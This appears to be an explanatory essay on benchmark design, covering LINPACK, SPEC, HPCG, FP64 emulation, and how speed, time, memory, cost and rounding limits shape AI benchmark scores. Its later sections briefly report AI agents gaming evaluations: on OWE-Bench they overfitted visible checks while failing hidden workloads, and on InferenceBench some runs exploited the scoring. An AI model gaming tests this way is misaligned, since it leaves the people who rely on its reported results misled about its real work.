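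Most changes help some users and not others, so it matters how many programs share the gain and how much of it they get.

### Matrix300

In 1991, a performance gain that helped very few programs distorted a widely used benchmark from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). People from the computer industry had founded SPEC in the late 1980s to compare workstations. Its first suite, released in October 1989, had ten programs, most of them in everyday use, such as a C compiler and a circuit simulator. For each program, testers divided its running time on an older computer, the VAX-11/780, by its time on the new machine. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios (the tenth root of their product).

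One of the ten benchmarks, matrix300, only multiplied matrices. According to the textbook extract *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, it spent 99 per cent of its time in a single line of code. Kuck & Associates sold a program called KAP that rewrote Fortran code before compilation. KAP rearranged the loops so the processor worked on blocks small enough to stay in the cache, which is also the idea behind a tuned gemm. Brian Case explained in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (1992) that this made matrix300 at least five times as fast.

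The textbook extract compares results for one IBM workstation with an ordinary and an enhanced compiler. The enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times as fast, at 729.8 times the speed of the VAX. The other nine programs ran about 30 to 140 times as fast as the VAX, and eight of them hardly changed. The ninth, nasa7, also improved, and the testers had used special compiler settings for both it and matrix300.

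A geometric mean limits the damage from one such result, but doesn't remove it. Suppose a machine runs all ten programs 50 times as fast as the VAX, so its score is 50. A new compiler then makes matrix300 nine times as fast and changes nothing else:

(50⁹ × 450)^(1/10) = 50 × 9^(1/10) ≈ 62.3

The score rises by 25 per cent, although nine of the ten programs run no faster. (An ordinary average would have risen from 50 to 90.) SPEC later also reported a separate score for the six programs that did mostly floating-point arithmetic. The same change multiplies that score by 9^(1/6), a rise of 44 per cent.

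SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite. *The Trouble with Benchmarks* (Slater, 1992) reports that the floating-point score of IBM's top system fell from 160.9 on the old suite to 93.6 on the new one, mainly because matrix300 was removed. If that system had gained ninefold on matrix300, removing the gain would lower its score to about 112. Other changes would have to explain the rest of the fall, and the new suite did add nine floating-point programs.

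Matrix300 had also changed the comparison between manufacturers. In Case's figures, the floating-point score fell by 40 per cent for IBM's POWERstation 560 but by only 17 per cent for Sun's SPARCstation 2. The ratio of IBM's score to Sun's therefore fell by 28 per cent. According to Slater, Sun had never gained as much on matrix300, and he noticed that Sun was now quoting only the 1992 scores. IBM's press releases still gave the 1989 composite.

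Case calls KAP's kind of optimisation legitimate, and programs that multiply large matrices did run faster with it. But he objected that matrix300 had too much weight in the average, so the score overstated how much cache blocking helped typical programs.

Matrix300 also had its input numbers written into the program itself, so an aggressive compiler could work out most of the answer in advance and leave little to run. That speedup could help nobody outside the test. SPEC made all the programs in the new suite read their input from disk files.

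The 1992 suite also soon needed repairs. One of its programs was a spreadsheet that relied on curses, a library for displaying text on a terminal. Since the benchmark sent its output to a file, testers could raise the score by tuning curses without speeding up the spreadsheet's calculations. In September 1994 SPEC settled on a common version of the library. SPEC also added baseline reporting rules to limit the use of "esoteric compiler technology" in a benchmark meant to be generally applicable.

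TOP500, by contrast, lets each site use whatever BLAS library suits its machine. It guards against tuning for the test alone through its rules on hardware, which disqualify any system designed specifically to solve the LINPACK problem or assembled only to gain a place on the list (TOP500, 2026).

### Strassen's method

TOP500 also bans some software that would help users. The best-known example is Strassen's method, a way of multiplying matrices with fewer operations. When each matrix is divided into quarters, the ordinary method multiplies pairs of quarters eight times. Strassen's method needs seven multiplications and some extra additions, which take little time when the matrices are large. If a program multiplies the quarters in the same way, and then the quarters of those, the number of operations grows roughly as n^2.81 instead of n³. Mathematicians have since found methods with lower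 exponents, and the ban covers those too.

Strassen's method does save time, but it would make the TOP500 score exaggerate the machine's speed, because the score divides a fixed operation count by the running time. Suppose the fixed count is 800 billion operations and the machine does 100 billion per second. The ordinary method takes 8 seconds and scores 100 billion operations per second. One round of Strassen's method cuts the work to about 700 billion operations and the time to about 7 seconds. The score still uses the count of 800 billion, so it rises to about 114 billion operations per second, although the machine never exceeded 100 billion.

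Each round halves the block size in HPL, which limits how many rounds are possible. Two rounds would reduce Aurora's blocks from 384 to 96 and raise the score by at most 31 per cent, since (8/7)² is 1.31. That is more than the 22 per cent El Capitan would need to match LineShine.

Netlib says Strassen's method is banned because it distorts the measured rate, and notes that it can produce numerical errors 10 to 100 times larger than ordinary matrix multiplication does. TOP500 enforces the ban by requiring LU factorisation with the standard number of operations.

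LINPACK's ban on Strassen's method makes sense only because the benchmark reports a rate. A benchmark that reported the time needed to solve a fixed problem to a given accuracy could allow the method and still be useful. But its results would be less informative about the hardware, because a shorter time could come from either a faster machine or a better algorithm.

### Emulated 64-bit arithmetic

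Recent chips raise the same issue on a larger scale. AI programs mostly use low-precision numbers, so chip designers have put more and more of the hardware into tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices of them. Nvidia's B200 can do 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second and 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones. The later B300 can do only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second.

Software can use the fast 8-bit units to produce 64-bit results. The usual method is the Ozaki scheme, which Ozaki and colleagues proposed in 2012 (Mukunoki 2025, *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*).

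It works like long multiplication. Suppose a calculator accepts only two-digit numbers and the problem is 4,712 × 3,586. The first number splits into 47 and 12, and the second into 35 and 86. The calculator can do all four multiplications: 47 × 35 = 1,645, 47 × 86 = 4,042, 12 × 35 = 420 and 12 × 86 = 1,032. Moving each product to its proper place and adding gives 16,450,000 + 404,200 + 42,000 + 1,032 = 16,897,232.

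The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices. It splits A and B into slices of 8-bit integers, multiplies the slices on the tensor cores, then scales and adds the products. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, which fill eight slices if each slice also stores a sign. Multiplying every slice of A by every slice of B would take 64 matrix multiplications, but dropping the products too small to affect the result leaves 36. Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues found an encoding that needs only seven slices, and so 28 multiplications (*Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, 2025).

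A newer version, Ozaki II, works with remainders instead of slices. For example, 17 × 12 can be found from remainders after division by 5, 7 and 9. The remainders of 17 are 2, 3 and 8, and those of 12 are 2, 5 and 3. Multiplying them in pairs, and again keeping only the remainders, gives 4, 1 and 6. The only number below 315 (5 × 7 × 9) with those remainders is 204, the correct answer. Ozaki II uses 15 or 16 divisors close to 256, so the remainders fit in 8 bits, and it needs one matrix multiplication for each divisor.

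Sixteen 8-bit multiplications can take less time than one 64-bit multiplication if the 8-bit units are more than 16 times as fast. On the B200 their theoretical peak speed is 112.5 times as high, so emulation could make DGEMM at most 7 times as fast. The real gain is smaller because the software also has to convert the matrices and reassemble the result.

Accuracy depends on the numbers in the matrices. A 64-bit floating-point number has its own exponent, which records how large or small it is, but the 8-bit whole numbers don't, so all the numbers in a row share one scale. If a row contains both 5,000,000 and 0.003, the slices must cover the whole range between them, or the small number loses digits. Covering every value that 64-bit arithmetic allows would take about 2,100 bits, far too many to be practical.

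Nvidia and AMD disagree about how serious this is. Schwarz and colleagues at Nvidia describe software that inspects the matrices before each multiplication, estimates how many bits it needs, and switches to ordinary 64-bit arithmetic when emulation would be unsafe or slow. They call the method production-ready and report that the checks add less than 10 per cent to the running time. In their tests, emulated DGEMM was up to 2.3 times as fast as the native version on Nvidia's GB200 and up to 13.2 times as fast on its RTX Pro 6000.

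In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues at AMD (2026) tested what happens without such a switch. They multiplied the columns of a random matrix A by various powers of two and divided the matching rows of B by the same powers. These changes cancel out in exact arithmetic, and native 64-bit arithmetic gave the same product as before. Ozaki II with 16 divisors lost accuracy even when the powers were modest, and its results were visibly wrong once they reached about 2³⁴.

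The AMD researchers ran a program that uses a fixed number of divisors, so their test doesn't show that Nvidia's software would fail. Nvidia's safeguard should detect such matrices and switch back to native arithmetic, which would give the correct answer but very slowly on a chip like the B300.

The AMD researchers' broader objection is that emulation speeds up only large, dense matrix multiplications. On the B200 and AMD's MI355X, emulation with 8-bit integers beat native DGEMM only for matrices of about 4,096 by 4,096 or larger, and for the largest matrices it roughly tripled the memory needed. The researchers estimate that large, dense multiplications dominate less than 10 per cent of scientific computing, which is plausible given that the 77 supercomputing benchmarks mentioned earlier spent an average of 3.5 per cent of their time in gemm.

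In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026), director of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, makes the strongest case for the other side. He argues that programs can recast many other scientific calculations as 8-bit matrix multiplications too. His argument rests on a performance model with explicit conditions, and he accepts some exceptions. For instance, given the current overhead of converting numbers, he thinks programs should still use native arithmetic to multiply a sparse matrix (one made up mostly of zeros) by a vector.

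Both companies have products at stake. Nvidia lists its Rubin chip at 33 trillion native 64-bit operations per second and about 200 trillion for emulated DGEMM. AMD plans the MI430X with strong native 64-bit arithmetic, but its MI455X, designed for AI, performs only 5 trillion 64-bit operations per second.

TOP500 doesn't accept emulated runs. Its rules exclude methods that "emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic", as well as the mixed-precision method that HPL-MxP allows. The wording about integers doesn't cover emulation on 8-bit floating-point units, but *Ozaki 2.5* (2026), a companion to Matsuoka's paper, confirms that TOP500 currently rejects emulated DGEMM in general. Nvidia's HPL program offers emulation for experiments, but the company's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Nvidia and fp64?*, lists it as off by default.

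The ban has a large effect on the scores. *Ozaki 2.5* estimates that 10,000 Rubin chips with emulation would reach 1.4 to 2.0 exaflop/s on HPL, depending on how strict the accuracy guarantee is. That would put them second or third on the list. With native arithmetic and the same allowance for other delays, they would reach about 0.25 to 0.28 exaflop/s and rank twelfth.

HPL's accuracy check probably wouldn't expose the weakness the AMD researchers found. HPL fills its matrix with random numbers of similar size, which is the easy case for the Ozaki scheme, and *Ozaki 2.5* reports that such runs routinely pass.

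An emulated score would therefore be accurate for people who multiply large matrices and far too high for many others. Świrydowicz and colleagues examined 131 kernels from 11 scientific applications and benchmarks on current AMD chips. Memory speed limits most of the kernels on those chips, but they project that native 64-bit speed would limit about 50 of them on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. For users of those 50 kernels, the relevant speed on Rubin is the native 33 trillion operations per second, not the emulated 200 trillion.

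### HPL and HPCG

Even without emulation, HPL is a poor guide to the speed of programs that can't keep the arithmetic units busy. HPCG shows how large the difference can be. It also solves Ax = b, but its matrix is sparse, as the matrices in simulations of heat or airflow usually are. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess step by step. Each step multiplies the sparse matrix by a vector, so the processor does only about two operations for each number it loads from the matrix.

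The table shows the top eight machines in the June ranking from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). In November, TOP500 (2026) reported no changes in the HPL top ten, and LineShine still led HPCG with the same score.

| Machine | HPCG rank | HPL rank | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 1 | 1 | 22.00 | 2,198 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 2 | 2 | 17.41 | 1,809 | 1.0% |
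| Fugaku | 3 | 9 | 16.00 | 442 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 4 | 3 | 14.05 | 1,353 | 1.0% |
| HPC7 | 5 | 6 | 5.95 | 572 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 6 | 4 | 5.61 | 1,012 | 0.6% |
| LUMI | 7 | 11 | 4.59 | 380 | 1.2% |
| CHIE-4 | 8 | 21 | 3.76 | 135 | 2.8% |

Fugaku, a Japanese machine, ranks ninth on HPL, with a fifth of LineShine's speed, but third on HPCG, with 73 per cent of LineShine's speed. Some other changes in rank mean less, because not every site submits an HPCG result. JUPITER Booster, fifth on HPL, had no HPCG result by June.

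Memory bandwidth explains most of LineShine's low HPCG score. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists a peak of 60.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of about 4 trillion bytes per second for each processor. Each number stored in a sparse matrix typically takes 12 bytes, 8 for its value and 4 for its position. The memory can therefore deliver about 330 billion matrix entries per second, enough for about 670 billion operations, or 1.1 per cent of the processor's peak. LineShine's HPCG score is 0.8 per cent of its peak, so better software could raise it by a factor of about 1.4 at most.

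A real application on LineShine runs at a similar rate. Dongarra reports that a simulation of a brain with 100 trillion synapses reached 24.44 petaflop/s on 18,432 of the machine's nodes. That is 1.1 per cent of those nodes' 64-bit peak. Other programs do better or worse, but a reader of the HPL list would expect about 80 per cent.

Dongarra himself is one of HPL's best-known critics. *Confessions of an Accidental Benchmarker*, a 2013 presentation by Dongarra, Luszczek and Heroux, explained that HPL had ranked machines in much the same order as full-scale applications in the early 1990s. Manufacturers who designed for a high HPL score therefore also made their customers' programs faster. That link had since weakened, especially for programs that solve partial differential equations, which are behind most physical simulations. HPL reuses each number many times, so extra arithmetic units raise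 its score even when they would sit idle for lack of data in real programs. The three thought that designing for HPL could add components that users don't need, and that a machine able to reach 1 exaflop/s on HPL might be "very unattractive for real applications".

Five machines now exceed that speed, and the last prediction looks too pessimistic. Dongarra reports that scientists used LineShine for 14 entries to the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes for scientific supercomputing, and that six became finalists. But the money may not have gone on the right components, since a machine with less arithmetic capacity and faster memory might have served some of the same projects better.

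The three also objected to the time and money the test took. HPL ran for about 23 hours on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and used about $8,600 worth of electricity. The machine could do no other work during that time.

Even so, they wanted to keep HPL and proposed HPCG as an additional ranking. HPL is easy to run, its results are easy to check, and outsiders can understand it. It also stress-tests new machines, and dropping it would break a record that goes back decades. For the score itself, they claimed only that a computer that does badly on LINPACK will probably disappoint its users on their own applications. Hemsoth (2014), in *New HPC Benchmark Delivers Promising Results*, reports Dongarra taking the same position a year later.

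That claim is easier to defend than the idea that a high score means applications will run fast, but comparing Aurora with Fugaku shows its limits. Aurora is 2.3 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL, but Fugaku is 2.9 times as fast as Aurora on HPCG. Changing the task shifts their relative speed by a factor of 6.5. Tuning HPL could not produce a shift that large, because even a perfect run would raise Aurora's score by a factor of only 1.96. Testers also tune HPCG, so some of the shift may come from unequal tuning effort.

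Library tuning still matters on a new chip. Dongarra reports that a gemm written specially for LineShine's processor ran between 1.11 and 1.75 times as fast as the vendor's library. Such a gain benefits every program that multiplies large matrices, but it can't raise an HPL score above the machine's theoretical peak. JUPITER Booster's peak is 1.226 exaflop/s, so no library could bring it close to LineShine's 2.198.

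Premise 3 is therefore false for the largest machines on the list. Their HPL scores mainly reflect the hardware, but only its speed at dense 64-bit arithmetic. This narrow choice of task is HPL's main weakness, and requiring every entrant to use the same library, as SPEC did with the curses library, would not fix it.

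## Speed scores and correctness scores

Premise 4 is that AI scores depend on tuned kernels and scaffolds the way LINPACK scores depend on gemm. The main objection to the claim about kernels is that LINPACK measures speed, while AI capability tests measure whether answers are correct.

Suppose an engineer doubles the speed of the gemm that runs a model, and the new routine returns exactly the same numbers, without the small rounding differences that a new kernel can introduce. Given the same random choices, the model produces the same tokens. If it answered 150 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions correctly (75.8 per cent) before the change, it still does, and the test finishes sooner. On the Xeon server described earlier, doubling gemm's speed would have multiplied the HPL score by about 1.6.

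This objection doesn't apply to AI benchmarks that score speed, and it weakens when a test limits time, memory or money.

### MLPerf

The AI benchmark most like LINPACK is MLPerf Inference, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. It measures how quickly systems can run AI models, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). For each test, MLCommons fixes the model and the inputs and sets an accuracy target, typically 99 per cent of a reference version's accuracy. A result below the target is invalid, and accuracy above it doesn't improve the score. The target serves the same purpose as LINPACK's error check, but it gives entrants more freedom to lower the precision, to 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, if the answers stay accurate enough.

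For language models, the score is the number of tokens the system produces per second. In the "offline" scenario, all the inputs are available from the start. In the "server" scenario, requests arrive at random times, and the system has to answer nearly all of them within a set time limit.

In MLPerf's closed division, entrants must run the same model without retraining it, so differences in score come from the hardware and the serving software. The open division lets entrants alter, retrain or replace the model. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* points out that AMD entered one video model in the open division, which limits comparison with closed results. Even the closed division resembles HPL more than it does the n=100 benchmark, because entrants may write their own kernels.

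In the closed division, software alone has produced large gains. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens per second on the DeepSeek-R1 server test in April 2026 as in its first results six months earlier. Nebius, a cloud company, achieved this gain on the same type of hardware with the same power supply. The table adds later results from NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* and two from Lambda, another cloud company, reported in NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*.

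| Comparison | What changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 on DeepSeek-R1, over six months | Software | up to 2.7× |
| NVIDIA systems, April to September 2026 | Software | up to 1.6× |
| HGX B200 on Llama 3.1 8B | Software | 1.09× |
| GB300 against HGX B200 on GPT-OSS-120B | Hardware | 1.29× |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 against GB300 NVL72 | New system | up to 3.7× |

NVIDIA's figures are its best cases, and the first results on a new system are easy to beat, as Buffalo's old library was. The 9 per cent gain may be more typical of a well-tuned setup. Even so, 2.7 is twice the gain that Goto's library brought at Buffalo.

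Only part of the speedup came from faster arithmetic. In *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, an executive interviewed by taekim credited better compute kernels, better kernels for communication between chips, and multi-token prediction. With multi-token prediction, the system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, which is faster than producing them one by one.

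The 2.7-fold rise did not come from better chips, so the inference from LINPACK works quite well here. But the rise is unrelated to how capable DeepSeek-R1 is, because the model's weights stayed the same and its accuracy only had to meet the target.

### Time limits

Speed affects a correctness score when the test stops a model before it finishes. Suppose an agent has 60 minutes for a task. The model can produce at most 60 × 60 × 40 = 144,000 tokens at 40 tokens a second, or 288,000 at 80. If the task takes 200,000 tokens, the same weights fail on the slower service and can succeed on the faster one.

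Agents also spend time waiting for the commands they run. If compiling and testing take up 20 of the 60 minutes, the two allowances shrink to 96,000 and 192,000 tokens, and the attempt fails on both services. A token limit would avoid this problem because it allows the same amount of output at any speed.

MLPerf measures how many tokens a system produces for all its users together. A provider can raise that total by handling more requests at once, without finishing any single request sooner, so a higher MLPerf score doesn't necessarily mean that each user gets a faster response.

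How much a time limit matters depends on how often attempts run into it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 they did so often. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that over half of all failed attempts had run out of time. The share ranged from 18 per cent with Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Code. (Running out of time doesn't guarantee failure. The grader still checks whatever the agent left behind, and 11.8 per cent of these attempts passed.)

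Under the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic one. Buchanan and colleagues then allowed up to 32 times as long, which closed most of that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The gaps shrank because Codex had mainly been helping the models finish sooner.

Smaller open models such as Gemma 4 31B solved more tasks as the time limit grew, but they levelled off below the strongest models, so faster kernels couldn't have closed the gap.

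*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the speed of the inference service can change Terminal-Bench 2 scores by 5 to 10 points, and that the benchmark's time and memory limits have effects of similar size.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic notes that a slower service completes fewer steps before the time limit, and says it used its production service for the published Terminal-Bench 2.0 score of 82 per cent. The score rose to 92.1 per cent with repaired tasks and four-hour limits, roughly four times the usual, and GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3 to 75.3 per cent.

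Time doesn't explain all of these gains, because repairs to the tasks also raised scores. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that fixing 28 of the 89 tasks raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code by 12.1 points, though some of those fixes were larger resource budgets. The gap between the two models changed less than their scores did, with Mythos Preview's lead growing from 13.7 points to 16.8.

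Changing the limits can also break a leaderboard's rules. In September 2025 the company OpenBlock Labs submitted what looked like the top score on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the company had given every task 30 minutes, although most had a limit of five. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for three. The maintainers removed the score, but the company reran the test under the proper limits and took first place again, so the extra time hadn't decided the ranking.

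On other tests, time limits hardly affect scores. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), only 3.8 per cent of runs reached the five-hour limit. Those runs averaged 20.7 points, against 33.2 for the rest. If extra time had raised them to 33.2, the overall score would have risen by 0.038 × 12.5, or about half a point. Even that may be too high, since the hardest tasks ran out of time most often and would probably have scored poorly anyway.

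*AlphaDiana* (2026) tested models and systems on reasoning problems with checkable answers, then rescored the same attempts under shorter limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, at least one shorter limit preserved 99 per cent of the original accuracy. Slightly faster or slower serving would therefore have made little difference to most of those scores.

### Limits that change behaviour

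A time limit can also affect a score without cutting any run short. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave models 26 long engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. In one experiment, they told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher when told eight, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. None of the runs reached its limit, because the model had paced its work to the time it expected to have.

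The time limit also changed which model came first. Cole and colleagues ran six models at limits from 1/128 of the full time to all of it. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and with the full time Fable 5.2 led by 54.6 per cent to 44.2 per cent.

These results also give a rough estimate of how much faster serving would raise scores. Doubling the time limit added about 5 points for the GPT models, and for the Claude models from about 2 points at the shortest limits to 10 at the longest. At the longer limits, though, the Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to run. Doubling the token speed would shorten only the other half, so a model could do a third more work in the same time. That is about 0.4 of a doubling, which would add perhaps 4 points if the gains are spread evenly.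 The effect is probably larger on OWE-Bench than on ordinary tests, because its tasks have no pass mark and leave room for improvement until the end.

A few tests deliberately include speed in the score. *ARE* (2025) describes the Gaia2 benchmark, in which some scenarios require an agent to act at the right moment. The simulated clock advances by however long the model takes to generate its output, and serving speed significantly changes the score. This is reasonable for an assistant that has to react to events, but the score then depends on both the model and the service running it.

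### Memory and processor limits

Coding agents run their commands in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own allowance of memory and processor time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much that allowance matters. Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

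Anthropic's cluster killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's provider allowed brief spikes above them.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The table shows the three settings with published error rates.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Pass rate compared with strict enforcement |
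|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times as much | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources prevented crashes but hardly affected the pass rate, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the pass rate rose by almost 4 because agents could use approaches that had been impossible with fewer resources.

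One task involves fitting a statistical model, and some AI models start by installing many Python packages. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other AI models write the mathematics with Python's standard library and don't need the packages. The memory limit therefore affects which model does better, as well as how well they all do.

The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that quintupling the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Epoch AI similarly judges that the environment usually matters much less than the scaffold, unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat. Anthropic tested only its own models rigorously, but it advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points when the models' setups are undocumented or different.

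Adding memory is more like adding processors at Buffalo than installing Goto's library, because it doesn't involve tuned kernels. Serving speed may also affect scores. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its service slows down when it is busy, but it hasn't measured the effect.

Test designers can largely remove these influences. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's approach of running tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the results. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Faster kernels would now change most leading models' Terminal-Bench scores very little.

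### Cost budgets

When a benchmark limits spending, software speed can still affect the score by changing the price of tokens. If a provider's software produces 2.7 times as many tokens on the same hardware, the hardware cost of each token falls by 63 per cent. If the provider passed the full saving on to customers, a fixed budget would buy 2.7 times as many tokens. Prices also depend on competition and profit margins, so a score under a cost limit partly reflects business decisions.

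Most published scores have no such limit, but adding one could change the rankings. Terminal-Bench reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8, but that Sol cost about 40 per cent less. A tight budget would probably have given Sol a clear win.

Cole and colleagues compared models at many spending levels on OWE-Bench. Fable 5.2 scored highest overall, at an average cost of $105 per attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol was the best choice for budgets between about $0.33 and $50, and reached 41.2 per cent at its full time limit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest on smaller budgets. The dollar figures use list prices and exclude the cost of the GPUs that some tasks required.

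### When the answer is a kernel

Some benchmarks score a model on how fast the kernels it writes run. KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in 2025, consists of 250 programs written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For each one, the model has to write GPU code that does the same work faster. An answer counts only if its output is correct and it beats the PyTorch version by a chosen factor. OWE-Bench includes similar tasks, and it counts a kernel's speed only if the kernel works on inputs of unfamiliar sizes.

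This blurs the line between speed scores and correctness scores less than it seems to, because two sets of kernels are involved. The test times the kernel that the model writes as its answer. Other kernels run the model while it writes. If an engineer makes those twice as fast, the submitted code and its score stay the same, unless the model had been running out of time. The benchmark rates the model as a programmer, so the model's position is like Goto's rather than the Buffalo cluster's.

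Tuned libraries can still affect the result, but they lower the score instead of raising it as they do in LINPACK. Suppose a model's kernel takes 2 milliseconds and the PyTorch version takes 3, a speedup of 1.5. If the chip's vendor then improves its library and the PyTorch version takes 1.6 milliseconds, the same kernel has a speedup of 0.8 and no longer counts. OWE-Bench largely avoids this by scoring its GPU kernels against an estimate of what the hardware could achieve.

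*InferenceBench* (2026) has agents tune the software that serves a language model, much as MLPerf entrants do. It tested three Claude 4.5 models with time limits of one to eight hours. More time helped the stronger models at first, but the gains soon stalled and then reversed slightly, partly because more of the final runs were broken or had exploited the scoring. Even the best agents did worse overall than an automated search that used no agent. Those models are now old, and on OWE-Bench, all six of the newer models that Cole and colleagues ran at different time limits scored higher with more time.

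Models that write fast code can also repeat the mistake of matrix300, where a large speedup on one test program helped almost nothing else. One OWE-Bench task was to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices. GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them. Gemini 4 Argon wrote shortcuts for the functions it could see that failed on the hidden ones. Across the benchmark's software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

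## Rounding differences between kernels

Changing the kernel can change which questions a model answers correctly, even on a test without a time limit. The faster gemm imagined in the previous section returned the same numbers as the old one, but real kernels often round differently. Still, AI scores would depend on gemm the way LINPACK scores do only if a vendor could raise them by tuning it. In the experiments so far, rounding differences have lowered scores about as often as they have raised them.

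### From a rounded sum to a different answer

The order in which a computer adds numbers affects the total because it rounds after each addition. Developers commonly run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. The smallest number above 1 that it can store is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

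(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds to 1

In the first order, the two small numbers add up to more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. In the second, each small number is less than half the gap, so adding it to 1 leaves 1. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give about 1.0043.

Each number that gemm produces is a sum of products, often thousands of them. How the kernel divides this work among a GPU's cores determines the order of the additions. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab shows that this order isn't random. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

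The order of addition does change with the size of the job. An inference server handles requests from several users together, in a batch. A large batch has enough work to give each core complete sums, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the parts at the end. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The order can also vary with the type of chip, the number of chips and the engine.

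These differences can change the next token when the two most likely ones have similar probabilities. In one run that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. At temperature 0 the engine always picks the most likely token, so the first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". Each token then becomes part of the input for the next one, so the rest of the text can be very different.

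Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a grader would accept either. A larger batch doesn't necessarily cause more divergence. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose answer changed at the 58th token in a batch of 8, but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128.

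### Scores across GPUs and batch sizes

Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding affects benchmark scores. They ran four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in vLLM. Two were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and two were ordinary chat models. They tested the models on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

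Each model ran every test on 12 setups, one for each combination of GPU type (Nvidia's A100 or L40S), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The temperature was 0, so without rounding differences a model's 12 scores on each test would have been the same.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the reasoning models, had the largest spread. With bfloat16, its AIME scores had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or fewer than three problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The chat models' standard deviations stayed below 2 points on every test.

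Reasoning models vary more, partly because they write more and so have more chances to reach a near-tie. On AIME, the length of a reasoning model's answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens, compared with about 120 to 210 for the chat models.

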